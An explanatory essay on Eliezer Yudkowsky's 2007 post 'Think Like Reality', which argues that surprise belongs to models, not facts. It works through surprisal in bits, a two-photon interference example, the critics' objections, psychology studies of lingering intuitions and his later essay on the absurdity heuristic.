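# "Think Like Reality": Yudkowsky's argument that weirdness is in the observer

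## What the essay argues

Eliezer Yudkowsky published the short essay *Think Like Reality* on 2 May 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. He argues that no true fact is weird in itself. A fact seems weird to someone when their picture of the world made it unlikely, and he says they should then change that picture. His main example is quantum physics, but he means the rule to apply to any subject, including other people's beliefs.

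*Think Like Reality* argues that a person's surprise at a phenomenon is a fact about the person's state of mind, not about the phenomenon. Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same argument about uncertainty in "Probability is in the Mind", according to his summary in *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, a guide to his 2008 posts on physics. Both essays began as blog posts, which later moved to the community site LessWrong, and both appear in the *Reductionism 101* part of his ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, where *Think Like Reality* is number 196 of 333.

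### From tigers to probabilities

The essay responds to people who call quantum physics weird because observation affects the thing observed, because distant particles show correlated behaviour, or because nobody can know a particle's position and momentum at the same time. Yudkowsky answers, "Quantum physics is not 'weird.' You are weird." He argues that the universe ran on quantum physics for some ten billion years before there was life on Earth, so if physics and human expectations disagree, the strangeness lies in the expectations.

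Yudkowsky attributes these wrong expectations to evolution, which produces designs that work but aren't clean. The human retina, for example, sits backwards, with the optic nerve running through the field of vision. Evolution also gave people a visual system for following medium-sized, lasting objects through three dimensions, because chasing tigers required it. "Tiger" is itself a rough category, since tigers came into existence gradually and no two are exactly alike. At the level where physical laws hold without exception, Yudkowsky says, there are no tigers and no lasting objects moving through three dimensions.

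The essay's appeal to evolution supports its argument less than its placement suggests. The evolutionary history of intuition explains why it might fail for electrons and removes one reason for trusting it there, but experiments are needed to show that it does fail.

The essay's central step is to treat intuitions as models: "Intuition is only a model by another name." A model here is anything that assigns probabilities to what may happen, whether a written theory or an untaught expectation. An intuition is a model that works without deliberate reasoning, and people feel its output as a sense of what is normal or strange. Intuitions can therefore be graded with the same arithmetic as written theories.

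The essay itself contains no arithmetic. Yudkowsky derives it in a longer work, *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, with a light that flashes red, green or blue at each press of a button. Suppose a forecaster gives green a 60% chance on the first press, sees green, then gives blue a 25% chance on the second press and sees blue. The forecaster's probability for the pair was 0.60 × 0.25, or 15%. Yudkowsky wants a score that comes out the same whether someone grades the two forecasts separately and adds the results, or grades the pair once. Probabilities multiply and the scores have to add, so the score must be a logarithm of the probability. With the sign turned round, so that a worse forecast gets a bigger number, this is the measure of surprise:

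surprise = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model assigned to what happened, and surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability 1 has no surprise, one with probability ½ has 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1000 has about 10. The forecaster's two results have 0.74 and 2.00 bits, which add up to the 2.74 bits for the pair scored as one event.

This is somewhat hard to apply to gut feelings. In the same work, Yudkowsky mocks people who say "98% certain" when they mean that they feel almost completely confident. For him, a probability is a number that someone can check against a long run of cases. A feeling of strangeness is more like that feeling of confidence than like a number that can be checked. The argument only needs the feeling to be a rough sign of low probability, which seems fair, but the feeling is too imprecise to convert into bits.

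Yudkowsky says a model that keeps giving tiny probabilities to the things that happen should be discarded, since "a good model assigns high probability to that which is actually the case". Because the probability p belongs to the model, so does the surprise. The top card of a shuffled pack carries 5.7 bits of surprise for an onlooker when it is turned over, and none for someone who has already peeked at it. As Yudkowsky writes, "Surprise exists in the map, not in the territory", where the map is a person's beliefs and the territory is the world itself. He treats "bizarre", "incredible", "anomalous" and "weird" the same way, as words that describe a fact only in relation to somebody's map.

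Yudkowsky's example from outside physics is the remark "I just don't understand how a PhD physicist can believe in astrology". The speaker may only be expressing disapproval. But if the remark is literally true, the speaker has a poor model of human psychology, and indignation makes that model harder to correct. Yudkowsky's explanation is that "People compartmentalize", meaning that a person can apply strict standards of evidence at work and drop them elsewhere. He adds that he now tries to avoid the idiom "I just don't understand how".

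The essay's diagnosis is better than its repair, which is to explain that "people compartmentalize." In *Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky insists that an explanation deserves credit only for the probabilities it assigned in advance, since any outcome can feel as if it "fits." "People compartmentalize" fits both the physicist who reads horoscopes and the one who laughs at them. Alan Gunn, a commenter on the original post, gave a better answer. He could understand a few physicists believing in astrology, but would be astonished if the proportion were not a lot lower than among Americans in general. That prediction could turn out to be wrong. His reply also separates two facts that the idiom runs together. Suppose each physicist has a one-in-a-thousand chance of believing in astrology. Learning that a particular colleague believes in it then provides about 10 bits of information, while learning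 that somebody among ten thousand physicists does provides practically none.

Yudkowsky says that nobody can force the change. Pretending that quantum physics feels natural when it feels strange is "denying your confusion, not becoming less confused". He thinks that dwelling on the strangeness also does harm, because it takes time that could go into revising the model and because each exclamation of "How bizarre!" brings back the old point of view. So he asks readers to change what they expect and let the feeling follow. People dispute whether the feeling does follow and whether it needs to.

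The other condition is to check first whether the alleged fact is true. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a fable he retells in *Technical Explanation*. A teacher shows her physics students a metal plate next to a hot radiator. The side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm, and she asks them to write down why. Some guess at air currents and others at strange patterns of metal in the plate, but none of them writes that it seems impossible. The teacher had turned the plate around before they came in. The students' ordinary model of heat was sound, and they needed to reject the assumption that the plate had stood that way all along. If they had paid attention to their surprise, it would have led them to the trick.

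A surprise therefore leaves open where the fault lies. Yudkowsky said as much in the comments the day after publication: if a theory seems bizarre, then either the theory is wrong or the intuitions need reshaping, and "you should be very sure of what reality is" before reshaping them. The essay's last line, that the problem is "you" and not the fact, applies only "if the fact checks out". (How much the strangeness of a claim should count while the checking is still going on is a separate matter, which he took up in a later essay on the absurdity heuristic.)

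Eleven months later, Yudkowsky restated the argument in *Quantum Explanations*, the opening post of his series on quantum physics, published on 9 April 2008. Much of it is the same, including the sentence about there being no surprising facts. He now grants that quantum mechanics is counterintuitive, "but that is a problem with your intuitions". He also promises to teach the people he scolded in 2007 for finding physics weird. He refuses to tell students that nobody understands the subject, or to start with "wave/particle duality", which he compares to starting chemistry students on the four elements. He says an electron is the same sort of thing at all times, and that people switch between two intuitions, one from billiard balls and one from water waves, neither of which applies.

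Yudkowsky also makes the claim slightly weaker in the 2008 restatement, which is useful. In the 2007 essay he tells the reader to discard a model that makes the facts surprising, but in the 2008 post he says only that the surprise "is no credit to that model".

### Two photons at a half-silvered mirror

The third post in the series, *Joint Configurations*, has an example simple enough to score predictions against. Two identical photons reach a half-silvered mirror at the same moment from different directions. Each can pass through or bounce off, and there is a detector on each of the two ways out. If the photons were billiard balls, each equally likely to take either exit, independently of the other, there would be four equally likely outcomes: both at detector 1, both at detector 2, and two ways of having one at each, so they would reach different detectors half the time.

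Quantum theory works with amplitudes instead of probabilities. An amplitude is a complex number, which may include a multiple of i, the square root of −1. Physicists get probabilities from amplitudes by taking the squared modulus of each (a² + b² for a + bi) and comparing the results. In Yudkowsky's version, the pair of photons starts with amplitude −1. Each photon that bounces off the mirror multiplies the amplitude by i, and each that goes straight multiplies it by 1.

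| First photon | Second photon | Amplitude | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| bounces | bounces | −1 × i × i = 1 | one at each detector |
| bounces | goes straight | −1 × i × 1 = −i | both at detector 1 |
| goes straight | bounces | −1 × 1 × i = −i | both at detector 2 |
| goes straight | goes straight | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 | one at each detector |

The top and bottom rows lead to the same result, so their amplitudes add to 1 + (−1) = 0. The amplitudes in the two middle rows each have a squared modulus of 1. The photons therefore always arrive together, at detector 1 in half of the runs and at detector 2 in the other half.

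The top and bottom rows are added because they describe the same configuration, even though the photons have swapped places in one of them. Each point in configuration space describes an arrangement of a whole system. For two particles on a line, one point in a plane gives both positions. In quantum theory, a point for two photons means "a photon here and a photon there", with no record of which is which, so swapping them gives the same point. If the photons were distinguishable, the two rows would be separate configurations, each with a squared modulus of 1, and the photons would part in half the runs, as the balls do. Reshuffling the probabilities of billiard balls could not produce the cancellation, because probabilities are never negative, so their sum cannot be smaller than any one of them.

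Yudkowsky says he did not perform the experiment, and he does not name the effect. It is the Hong–Ou–Mandel effect, which Chung Ki Hong, Zheyu Jeff Ou and Leonard Mandel demonstrated at the University of Rochester in 1987 with the same arrangement and result. Randles and van Enk (2025), in *Interference of interference effects*, count it among the standard kinds of interference.

Suppose we run the experiment twenty times with ideal photons and record only whether they leave together or apart. They leave together every time. The billiard-ball model gave this a probability of ½ on each run and the quantum model gave it a probability of 1, so the whole record has a surprisal of 20 bits under the first model and zero under the second. The record therefore favours the quantum model by 2²⁰ to 1, about a million to one. A person who began a billion to one in favour of billiard balls would still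 favour them by about 950 to 1, but ten more runs with the same result would bring the odds roughly level.

Real photons are never perfectly identical or timed. In the comments on *Joint Configurations*, Yudkowsky explains that a tiny error in timing produces only a tiny chance of a split, where both detectors go off. A sensible forecaster therefore gives a split some probability. If the quantum model gives it 1%, the model loses 0.3 bits over twenty runs without a split and would lose 6.6 bits on a single split. If the model gave a split zero probability, it would lose infinitely many bits the first time one occurred.

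The experiment rules out the picture of independent balls that Yudkowsky attributes to untrained intuition. Physicists who accept every number above still disagree about what an amplitude is and whether the many-worlds interpretation, in which every outcome of a measurement occurs in its own branch, is correct.

### Improbable things happen

On 5 May 2007, a reader signing as Andrew agreed with the general point but objected to the claim that there are no surprising facts. He called it "deterministic thinking" and wrote that surprising facts do turn up, though rarely.

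A lottery illustrates the objection. A draw of six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, so every result carries nearly 24 bits. That is more than the photons carried under the billiard-ball model, yet nobody concludes that the lottery works differently from how people thought. Yudkowsky uses the word "consistently" in describing a bad model, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a fair lottery produces results with tiny probabilities every week.

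Yudkowsky's earlier *Technical Explanation* contains the answer. The fair-coin model gives any particular sequence of twenty flips a probability of about one in a million, but this doesn't count against the model "so long as no other theory does better". If someone had written the exact sequence in a sealed envelope beforehand and given it a 99% chance, Yudkowsky would suspect the coin, provided that she had sealed one envelope and not a million. This condition matters because, after any sequence, a sceptic can invent the theory that someone fixed the coin to produce it. That theory predicts the data perfectly, but it was one of a million equally arbitrary theories, so it deserves only a millionth of their combined credence.

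The same point holds for the photons if the experimenter also records which detector fired. The billiard-ball model then gives each run's result a probability of ¼, and the quantum model gives it ½. Over twenty runs, that adds up to 40 bits of surprise under the billiard-ball model and 20 under the quantum model. The correct model's total is now the same as the wrong model's was under the simpler scoring. The evidence is the difference between the two models' totals, which is still 20 bits.

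We can sometimes tell that a model is bad without comparing it to a rival. Arbital's *Strictly confused*, an entry on an explanatory website, describes a test that compares the observed surprise with the amount the model predicted. If a model says a coin lands heads 90% of the time, it predicts about 47 bits of surprise from a hundred flips. If half the flips land tails, the surprise is about 174 bits, and something is wrong even if nobody has yet thought of a fair coin. The lottery passes this test at every draw, because 24 bits is the surprise we should expect from a fair lottery. But the test can miss a bad model. A fair-coin model predicts 100 bits of surprise from a hundred flips, and every possible sequence carries exactly 100, including a hundred heads. In that case, we need a rival model, a two-headed coin, to expose the mistake.

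A theory can always be compared with spreading probability evenly over the possible outcomes, as someone who knew nothing would (statisticians call this maximum entropy). In *Technical Explanation* Yudkowsky imagines a "stupid theory" about a number between 0 and 99 that puts 90% of its probability on the range from 0 to 9. When the number turns out to be 51, the surprise is about 10 bits under the theory but only 6.6 bits under the even spread. Anyone holding a theory like that would do better to drop it, even without a replacement.

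The line "There are no surprising facts, only models that are surprised by facts" is half right. No fact carries bits of surprise by itself. The winning lottery numbers carry 24 bits for an honest ticket-holder and none for a crook who rigged the draw. But the essay also says that surprise is "the measure of a poor hypothesis", which is false of raw surprise, because every draw of a fair lottery gives a very improbable result and the hypothesis that the lottery is fair is still correct. A hypothesis is in trouble when the data are more surprising under it than under a rival that was plausible beforehand, or much more surprising than they should have been if it were true. The billiard-ball picture of light is in trouble because it gave even odds to a result that quantum theory predicted in advance with near certainty.

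## The case for continuing to find reality strange

Within hours of the essay's publication, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong argued in its comments that a physicist who finds quantum mechanics strange will probably do better than one who has forced it to feel normal, so long as nobody reasons "this is weird, hence it is wrong". In his view, a physicist who is used to strangeness can find a new law weird and "cheerfully accept it", while one who has trained their instincts to fit the current theory must retrain them whenever the theory changes, and may resist the change for that reason. The next day, Armstrong wrote that his mathematical intuition had helped him through a course on quantum mechanics and relativity. He could derive the quantum results correctly, but they had offended his everyday intuition and still did. He asked what he would gain by making that intuition match the physics.

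Some history supports Armstrong. Another commenter, Ernie Bornheimer, quoted a passage by the linguist Noam Chomsky about Isaac Newton, who regarded his own discoveries about gravity as absurd and spent the rest of his life looking for a way round them. His discomfort did no obvious harm to mechanics. Albert Einstein is a harder case because he went some way from finding quantum theory weird to thinking it wrong, but his dislike was still productive. In 1935 he, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen published a puzzle about correlations between distant particles, which John Bell turned into a testable result in the 1960s. The experiments went against the picture Einstein wanted, but a physicist who found the correlations normal would have had less reason to write the puzzle down. Two famous physicists are a small sample, though, and Armstrong did not compare physicists who find quantum theory weird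 with those who don't.

The economist Robin Hanson, a regular writer on the same blog, doubted that anyone knew what to get used to. He quoted Niels Bohr as saying that anyone who isn't shocked by quantum theory hasn't understood it, and added that physicists still don't understand very well what the theory implies about what exists.

Mitchell Porter thought that getting used to quantum mechanics could do damage. On the prevailing interpretation, as he described it, a particle can have a position without having any particular position. Porter held that a property must take a definite value or not exist at all, and he called accepting anything else "a recipe for halting discovery". A friendlier comment by Hal Finney shows why this worry is reasonable. Finney said that quantum mechanics and relativity no longer seemed odd to him because he had known about them for so long, but that familiarity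 would have had the same effect if the theories had been wrong.

### Yudkowsky's dilemma

Yudkowsky's first reply, on 3 May, was a rueful "Never use quantum mechanics as an example of anything." He wished he had written about relativity instead. In a longer reply, he distinguished his certainty that photons have no individual identities from his belief in the many-worlds interpretation. That interpretation seemed "cut-and-dried correct" to him, but he granted that others might not see why, and that it was legitimate to ask which interpretation to treat as normal.

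In that reply he also said that either the bizarre-seeming theory is wrong or the intuitions "need reshaping". Writing to Porter later that day, he called this a dilemma and said, this time, that people must "eventually" discard one or the other.

This is much weaker than the essay's opening, where Yudkowsky writes that when he hears someone call quantum physics weird, he thinks, "This person will never understand physics no matter how many books they read." Joseph Knecht, another commenter, pointed out that this would rule out Einstein and Richard Feynman. The dilemma doesn't rule them out, since it allows someone to call a theory weird because it is wrong or missing a piece, and to keep doing so while they find out which.

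The feeling of strangeness is also useful because it is a sign that two of a person's models conflict, though it doesn't show which one is wrong. Someone who has trained the feeling away loses that sign. Yudkowsky's own account of quantum physics depends on this. He says that Feynman felt he didn't understand the theory, and that a further insight, many-worlds, was needed to make it seem normal. If Feynman had persuaded himself that the older account was natural, he would have had no reason to look for a better one. Porter could have made the same argument, although he thought many-worlds was as muddled as the interpretation it was meant to replace.

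The dilemma still conflates being wrong with needing to be discarded. If a theory and an intuition make incompatible predictions, at least one of them is wrong, but a person doesn't necessarily have to get rid of it. Armstrong singled out the word "need" and pointed out that if he knows an intuition is wrong about electrons, he can simply not trust it there. Bornheimer likewise thought that naive and real physics could "live side by side, each with its proper function". The billiard-ball picture fails for photons but works very well for billiards, so a person who discarded it would be worse off.

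The date is a separate problem with Yudkowsky's remark about Feynman. A commenter signing as Shakespeare's Fool had quoted Feynman telling an audience that his students don't understand the physics he teaches them because he doesn't either, and "Nobody does." The commenter attributed the quotation to a 1966 Nobel lecture, and Yudkowsky replied that Feynman wrote it before Hugh Everett's many-worlds idea had spread among physicists. But Goodreads' *QED Quotes* places the passage in Feynman's popular book *QED: The Strange Theory of Light and Matter*. The book came out in 1985 and grew out of lectures he first gave in New Zealand, according to *QED Lectures in New Zealand*, a page on a website about Feynman. An encyclopaedia entry, *QED (book)*, dates the lectures to 1979. Everett had proposed his interpretation in 1957, and Bryce DeWitt popularised and named it in the 1960s and 1970s, according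 to another encyclopaedia entry, *Many-worlds interpretation*.

So Yudkowsky's explanation probably fails for this passage, since the idea had been circulating for years. It may fit a similar line of Feynman's from the 1960s that people also quote. Yudkowsky's other complaint, that Feynman could vouch only for his own ignorance, still holds. The quotation also supports Armstrong's case, because Feynman shared a Nobel prize for his work on the theory he said he didn't understand.

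### Do old intuitions go away?

Yudkowsky said that his intuitions had changed. He was "proud to report" that it now seemed absurd to him for a thing to be in only one place. This is his own account of his feelings, given while he was arguing his case. Psychologists can test intuitions more reliably by timing people and counting their mistakes.

Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel published an influential experiment of this kind in 2012. Occidental College's *science fact or fiction* describes how they asked 150 undergraduates, who had taken more than three college courses in mathematics and science, to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as possible. The statements come in sets of four. In one set, science and untaught intuition agree that "rocks are composed of matter" is true and "numbers are composed of matter" is false. They disagree about the other two statements, since "air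 is composed of matter" is true but sounds false, and "fire is composed of matter" is false but sounds true. If learning science had erased the old intuition, the students should have found the statements about air and fire as easy as those about rocks and numbers, but they found them harder. The conflict appeared for 86% of the 50 concepts tested, according to *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016).

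Shtulman and Harrington gave the same 200 statements to 104 students and 48 older adults, including ten science professors. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* (Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues, 2021) tested 25 physicists on 128 statements, half about physics and half about biology. The table shows how much worse each group did on statements where intuition is misleading than on statements where intuition and science agree.

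| Study | Group | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Extra time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shtulman and Harrington | 27 older adults who weren't professors | 20 | 0.72 |
| Shtulman and Harrington | 11 humanities professors | 13 | 0.82 |
| Shtulman and Harrington | 10 science professors | 9 | 0.46 |
| Allaire-Duquette and colleagues | 25 physicists, on physics | 16 | 0.64 |
| Allaire-Duquette and colleagues | 25 physicists, on biology | 13 | 0.27 |

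The science professors lost the least accuracy. Their delay was also the shortest, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and with ten professors the study could easily have missed a real difference. The professors came from departments as varied as physics and kinesiology and answered questions on ten subjects, so most of the questions fell outside their expertise.

The physicists, who had doctorates, are better evidence because half of the statements they judged were about physics. Answering against the clock, they got 96.3% of the physics statements right when intuition agreed with science and 80.6% when it didn't. Brain scans showed more activity in frontal regions that psychologists associate with holding back a response, but Allaire-Duquette and colleagues advise caution about the scans because those regions have other functions too.

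A slow answer doesn't prove that someone holds a rival theory. People also take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, because penguins are less typical birds. They may be slow to classify air as matter for the same reason. The research on Alzheimer's disease that Shtulman and Harrington review is harder to explain this way. Patients who had plenty of time to answer tended to judge, as young children do, that the sun and the wind are alive and that flowers and trees are not. The childhood idea seems to have persisted into adulthood and resurfaced when the illness removed whatever had been suppressing it.

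Teaching seems to help people overrule their intuitions. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, tested 138 undergraduates before and after a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter, which explained the science and rebutted common misconceptions. On the subject they were taught, the students' accuracy gap between intuitive and counterintuitive statements shrank from 10 percentage points to 4. They also answered faster, but they sped up just as much on the subject they weren't taught, so practice explains the gain in speed. They apparently got better at resolving the conflict between science and intuition, but the conflict remained.

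None of these experiments tested quantum mechanics or measured whether anything felt weird. A physicist might take half a second longer to respond to a statement without finding it strange. The nearest evidence comes from *The neuroscience of advanced scientific concepts*, in which Mason, Schumacher and Just (2021) scanned ten physics professors while they thought about 45 concepts. Brain activity differed along a consistent dimension between ideas from modern physics, such as antiparticles and the multiverse, and classical ones, such as velocity. Physicists evidently form new mental representations for the modern ideas, which fits both Yudkowsky's report about himself and Armstrong's claim that a good trained intuition can coexist with an everyday one that the same ideas violate.

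On the evidence so far, Bornheimer was closer to the truth about training, since people learn to overrule an intuition more than they replace it. But the physicists' errors are also an answer to Armstrong's question about what he would gain. They presumably knew not to trust naive physics, yet it still misled them under time pressure. The tutorial suggests that practice at rejecting a specific misconception reduces such errors, even if the old idea never quite goes away. That is a more modest aim than making the universe feel normal, but it is enough for Yudkowsky's argument about prediction, which concerns the model a person relies on.

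Using relativity as the example instead of quantum mechanics would not have avoided this problem. A commenter, pnrjulius, wrote in 2012 that he was prepared to accept that there is no universal present moment, but that part of him still wondered which "now" was the real one. Relativity would have helped with Hanson's objection, though, because physicists argue much less about what it means.

### What should anyone find normal?

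Eighteen years after Hanson's comment, the journal *Nature* asked physicists what they thought quantum mechanics says about the world. It e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers, invited people at a centenary meeting as well, and received just over 1,100 responses. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of *Nature*'s report from July 2025, gives these figures for the respondents' favourite interpretations:

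| Interpretation | Share | Rough idea |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | A quantum object has no definite properties until someone measures it |
| Epistemic | 17% | The theory describes information, not the world itself |
| Many-worlds | 15% | Every outcome occurs, each in its own branch |
| Bohmian | 7% | Particles have definite positions, and a wave guides them |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% | Quantum states sometimes become definite by themselves |

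Only 24% thought that their favourite was correct. The others called it adequate, or useful in some circumstances. Most of the people *Nature* wrote to didn't answer, so the exact percentages may not hold for physicists in general, but only a very unrepresentative sample would hide a consensus.

The disagreement affects more of Yudkowsky's essay than he conceded in the comments. He gave up only the claim that the right interpretation is obvious, and still said that quantum mechanics shows "unambiguously" that reality is made of configurations. Physicists agree on the mathematics of configuration space, which is all that the photon experiment requires. But the essay says that reality itself is "a perfectly normal cloud of complex amplitude in configuration space". In the survey, 36% of respondents thought that the wavefunction, the mathematical description of that cloud, represents something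 real, while 47% called it a useful tool and 8% said it describes beliefs about the results of experiments. The majority may be wrong, but a reader can't learn what to find normal by asking physicists.

In the survey report, Robert Spekkens, a physicist who works on the foundations of quantum theory, makes a modern version of Porter's complaint. He told *Nature* that the philosophy behind the Copenhagen interpretation has become so normal that it no longer looks like an interpretation. Among respondents who had done research on foundations or philosophy, only 20% chose Copenhagen. A student in 1950 who took Yudkowsky's advice and worked until the textbook account felt natural would have ended up comfortable with Copenhagen, which Yudkowsky thinks is wrong. Sean Carroll, who favours many-worlds, agrees with Yudkowsky on the general point that a fundamental theory should be expected to require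 "a dramatic readjustment of our intuitions". But several of the interpretations require different readjustments.

In *The Weirdness of the World*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that this predicament extends to the largest questions about the mind and the cosmos. His "Universal Bizarreness" thesis is that every viable theory of these subjects conflicts sharply with common sense, so some bizarre view must be true. His "Universal Dubiety" thesis is that nobody can currently tell which one.

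Schwitzgebel's first long example concerns materialism, the view that everything is made of matter. Materialists normally accept that rabbits are conscious and that intelligent aliens could be too, even with bodies very unlike ours. Schwitzgebel imagines squid-like aliens whose brains are spread among detachable limbs that communicate by light. They write philosophy and discuss their dreams, so it would be prejudice to deny that they are conscious just because their bodies can separate. But the United States is also a spread-out system that processes information and responds to its surroundings. He concludes that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. A materialist who can't accept that has to give up something else, and Schwitzgebel thinks the alternatives are at least as hard to accept.

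Some of the disagreement with Yudkowsky is about words. By "weird" Schwitzgebel means contrary to what people find ordinary and easy to understand, and he says that our sense of normality is "no rigorous index of reality". Yudkowsky could accept both points. But Yudkowsky wants people to find the correct model and internalize it, whereas Schwitzgebel doesn't think anyone can find it yet, so he recommends spreading belief over a wide range of bizarre options. He also treats the clash with common sense as one reason to doubt these theories. The clash may justify less confidence in all of them, but it can't help anyone choose among them if they are about equally bizarre.

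Schwitzgebel's position is sound by Yudkowsky's own measure. If he divides his belief evenly among eight bizarre theories and then learns which is true, he receives 3 bits of surprise. None of it comes from the theory's being bizarre, since he expected that. He can keep calling the world weird while predicting it as well as the evidence allows.

They also disagree about whether the feeling is worth having. Yudkowsky considers time spent on incredulity wasted, while Schwitzgebel says that his greatest pleasure in philosophy is finding that something he had taken for granted might be false. The science journalist John Horgan goes further in Scientific American's *The Weirdness of Weirdness*, arguing that the universe, life and consciousness were each highly improbable, and that this improbability "is out there" and not only in people's heads. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against this claim,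 because calculating an improbability requires a model, and Horgan doesn't name one for the origin of the universe. Horgan is more convincing when he says that people who stop seeing the world as weird have lost something. Whether they have depends on what they value, and a better model of physics won't settle that question.

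## When absurdity is a good reason to disbelieve

*Think Like Reality* tells people to change their intuitions once a strange fact has been confirmed. But people usually have to judge a strange claim before anyone has checked it, and if the claim is about the distant future, nobody can check it yet. Yudkowsky discussed such claims in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, published on 5 September 2007, four months after the first essay.

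Yudkowsky argues that when people object that something is absurd, they are using a mental shortcut, the absurdity heuristic, by which they judge a claim less probable the less it resembles anything familiar. Psychologists had already described the reverse, the representativeness heuristic, by which people judge something probable because it looks typical. Absurdity bias is the error of using the absurdity heuristic where it is unreliable, or where better information should override it.

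Yudkowsky doesn't want people to give up the absurdity heuristic. Anyone who refuses to believe in water flowing upward or eggs unscrambling themselves will nearly always be right. He also suspects that people are more sensitive to absurdity when it might be a sign of cheating. A stranger who reports seeing a little blue man in the street seems merely odd, but people react more strongly to one who promises that the little blue man will bring a pot of gold in exchange for their wallet.

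### Where the heuristic fails

Yudkowsky says the absurdity heuristic goes wrong when someone knows the underlying laws but still judges a claim by surface appearances. A helium balloon is an example, because most objects fall and one that falls upward sounds absurd. A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms and a cubic metre of helium less than 0.2, so a balloon of that size can lift about a kilogram. Anyone who can do this calculation should believe the result, however odd it sounds.

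His historical example is Lee de Forest, an American radio inventor whom prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913 for selling stock in his Radio Telephone Company. De Forest had said it would be possible to send the human voice across the Atlantic "before many years", and the prosecutors called such statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". Radio had already carried Morse code across the ocean in 1901. A jury acquitted de Forest but convicted some of his co-defendants, and in 1915 engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris. The prosecutors were right to suspect the company's salesmanship, but the technology's apparent absurdity was bad evidence of fraud.

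In the second, broader circumstance, the overriding information may be abstract, such as a set of studies, with no law to calculate from. Yudkowsky's example is people who reject studies showing that extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health, on the grounds that everyone knows medicine cures. This example is weaker than the balloon because economists still argue about the finding, so someone might doubt it for good reasons.

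In the third case, there may be no better information, but the heuristic has stopped working because the surface rules are changing. Yudkowsky says this is true of the future, which is "unstable in its surface rules over fifty-year intervals". One commenter thought he had skipped the interesting question of which aspects of the world are stable, and for how long. People in 1907 would have been right to expect that people in 1957 would still marry, pay taxes and eat bread.

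Events can seem absurd and still obey physical laws. Yudkowsky says that, as far as anyone knows, no 20th-century event that would have seemed absurd in the 19th century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. Another commenter objected that nuclear reactions do break the law as people understood it in the 1850s, and that it survives because Einstein's E = mc² counts mass as a kind of energy. The objection has some force, because a physicist in 1850 could have used the law to dismiss a lump of metal that stays warm for centuries with nothing burning, as radium does. Still, the law has held up far better than common sense, and a claim that breaks it deserves much more suspicion than one that merely sounds unlike everyday life.

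### How much absurdity should count

Absurdity is evidence against a claim if false claims seem absurd more often than true ones do. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

posterior odds = prior odds × (share of true claims that seem absurd ÷ share of false claims that seem absurd)

Suppose that half of the true claims about some subject seem absurd when people first hear them, and that 90% of the false ones do. Learning that a claim seems absurd then multiplies its odds of being true by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. A claim that started with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, drops to about 12%, which is a reason to doubt it more but hardly a reason to laugh at it.

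The ratio depends on the subject. Very few honest business offers involve little blue men, so absurdity is strong evidence against an offer. In quantum physics, almost every true claim and most false ones seem absurd to a beginner, so a beginner's sense of absurdity is almost no evidence either way. The balloon claim is different because, once someone has done the calculation, the evidence for it is so strong that a factor of 0.56 would make no practical difference.

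Stories like de Forest's show that true claims sometimes seem absurd, but not how often false ones do, which is the other half of the ratio. A commenter made this point by quoting the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown."

### Worse than knowing nothing?

Yudkowsky's boldest claim is that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic "has done worse than maximum entropy", meaning worse than giving every possibility equal probability. People who relied on it ruled out what happened and "would have been better off saying 'I don't know'".

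A commenter doubted this. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky was surely right about things that looked absurd a hundred years ago and then happened, but called them "a highly self-selected sample". A fair test would cover all the predictions people made in 1900, and the commenter remembered reading a list from that year on which perhaps half the predictions had come true or nearly so.

The reply was that calling a claim absurd is a very strong bet against it. Suppose it means giving the claim a 1% chance, and one in ten such claims turns out to be true. Someone who says 1% loses a factor of ten on the true claim relative to someone who says 10%, and gains much less from being slightly more confident that the other nine are false.

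The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim. Assigning 1% to each of those ten claims gives the actual results a probability of 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.9%. Assigning 10% gives them 3.9%, about four times as much. Assigning 50%, as someone who knew nothing would, gives them only 0.1%. So someone who dismisses every claim as absurd is overconfident, but still gives the actual results about nine times the probability that someone who says "I don't know" does.

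The same comparison in bits of surprise shows where the balance tips. Someone who gives every absurd claim 1% receives 6.64 bits whenever one comes true and 0.014 bits whenever one doesn't, while a 50% guesser receives 1 bit every time. If a share f of the claims comes true, the two do equally well when

6.64f + 0.014(1 − f) = 1

which gives f ≈ 0.15. The sceptic therefore wins unless more than about 15% of absurd claims come true. More extreme sceptics have less room for error:

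| Probability given to every absurd claim | Share that must come true for a 50% guesser to do as well |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| One in a million | 5% |

Yudkowsky's claim does better if it is read as being about questions with many possible answers, because the future isn't a list of yes-or-no questions. For example, there might be twenty ways for people to light their homes in fifty years, one of which seems normal and nineteen absurd. A maximum-entropy forecast gives each of them 5%, while a sceptic gives the normal one 81% and the others 1% each. The maximum-entropy forecast then has 4.3 bits of surprise whatever happens. The sceptic's forecast has 0.3 bits if the normal one happens and 6.6 if an absurd one does. With these numbers, the sceptic does worse on average if the outcome is absurd more than about 63% of the time.

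So most absurd predictions can be false even if the future is usually absurd. Even if one of the nineteen strange kinds of lighting were certain to win, the other eighteen predictions would be wrong. Yudkowsky may well be right about people who expect the future to look like the present, but it doesn't follow that we should give any particular strange prediction a 50% chance, or even 10%.

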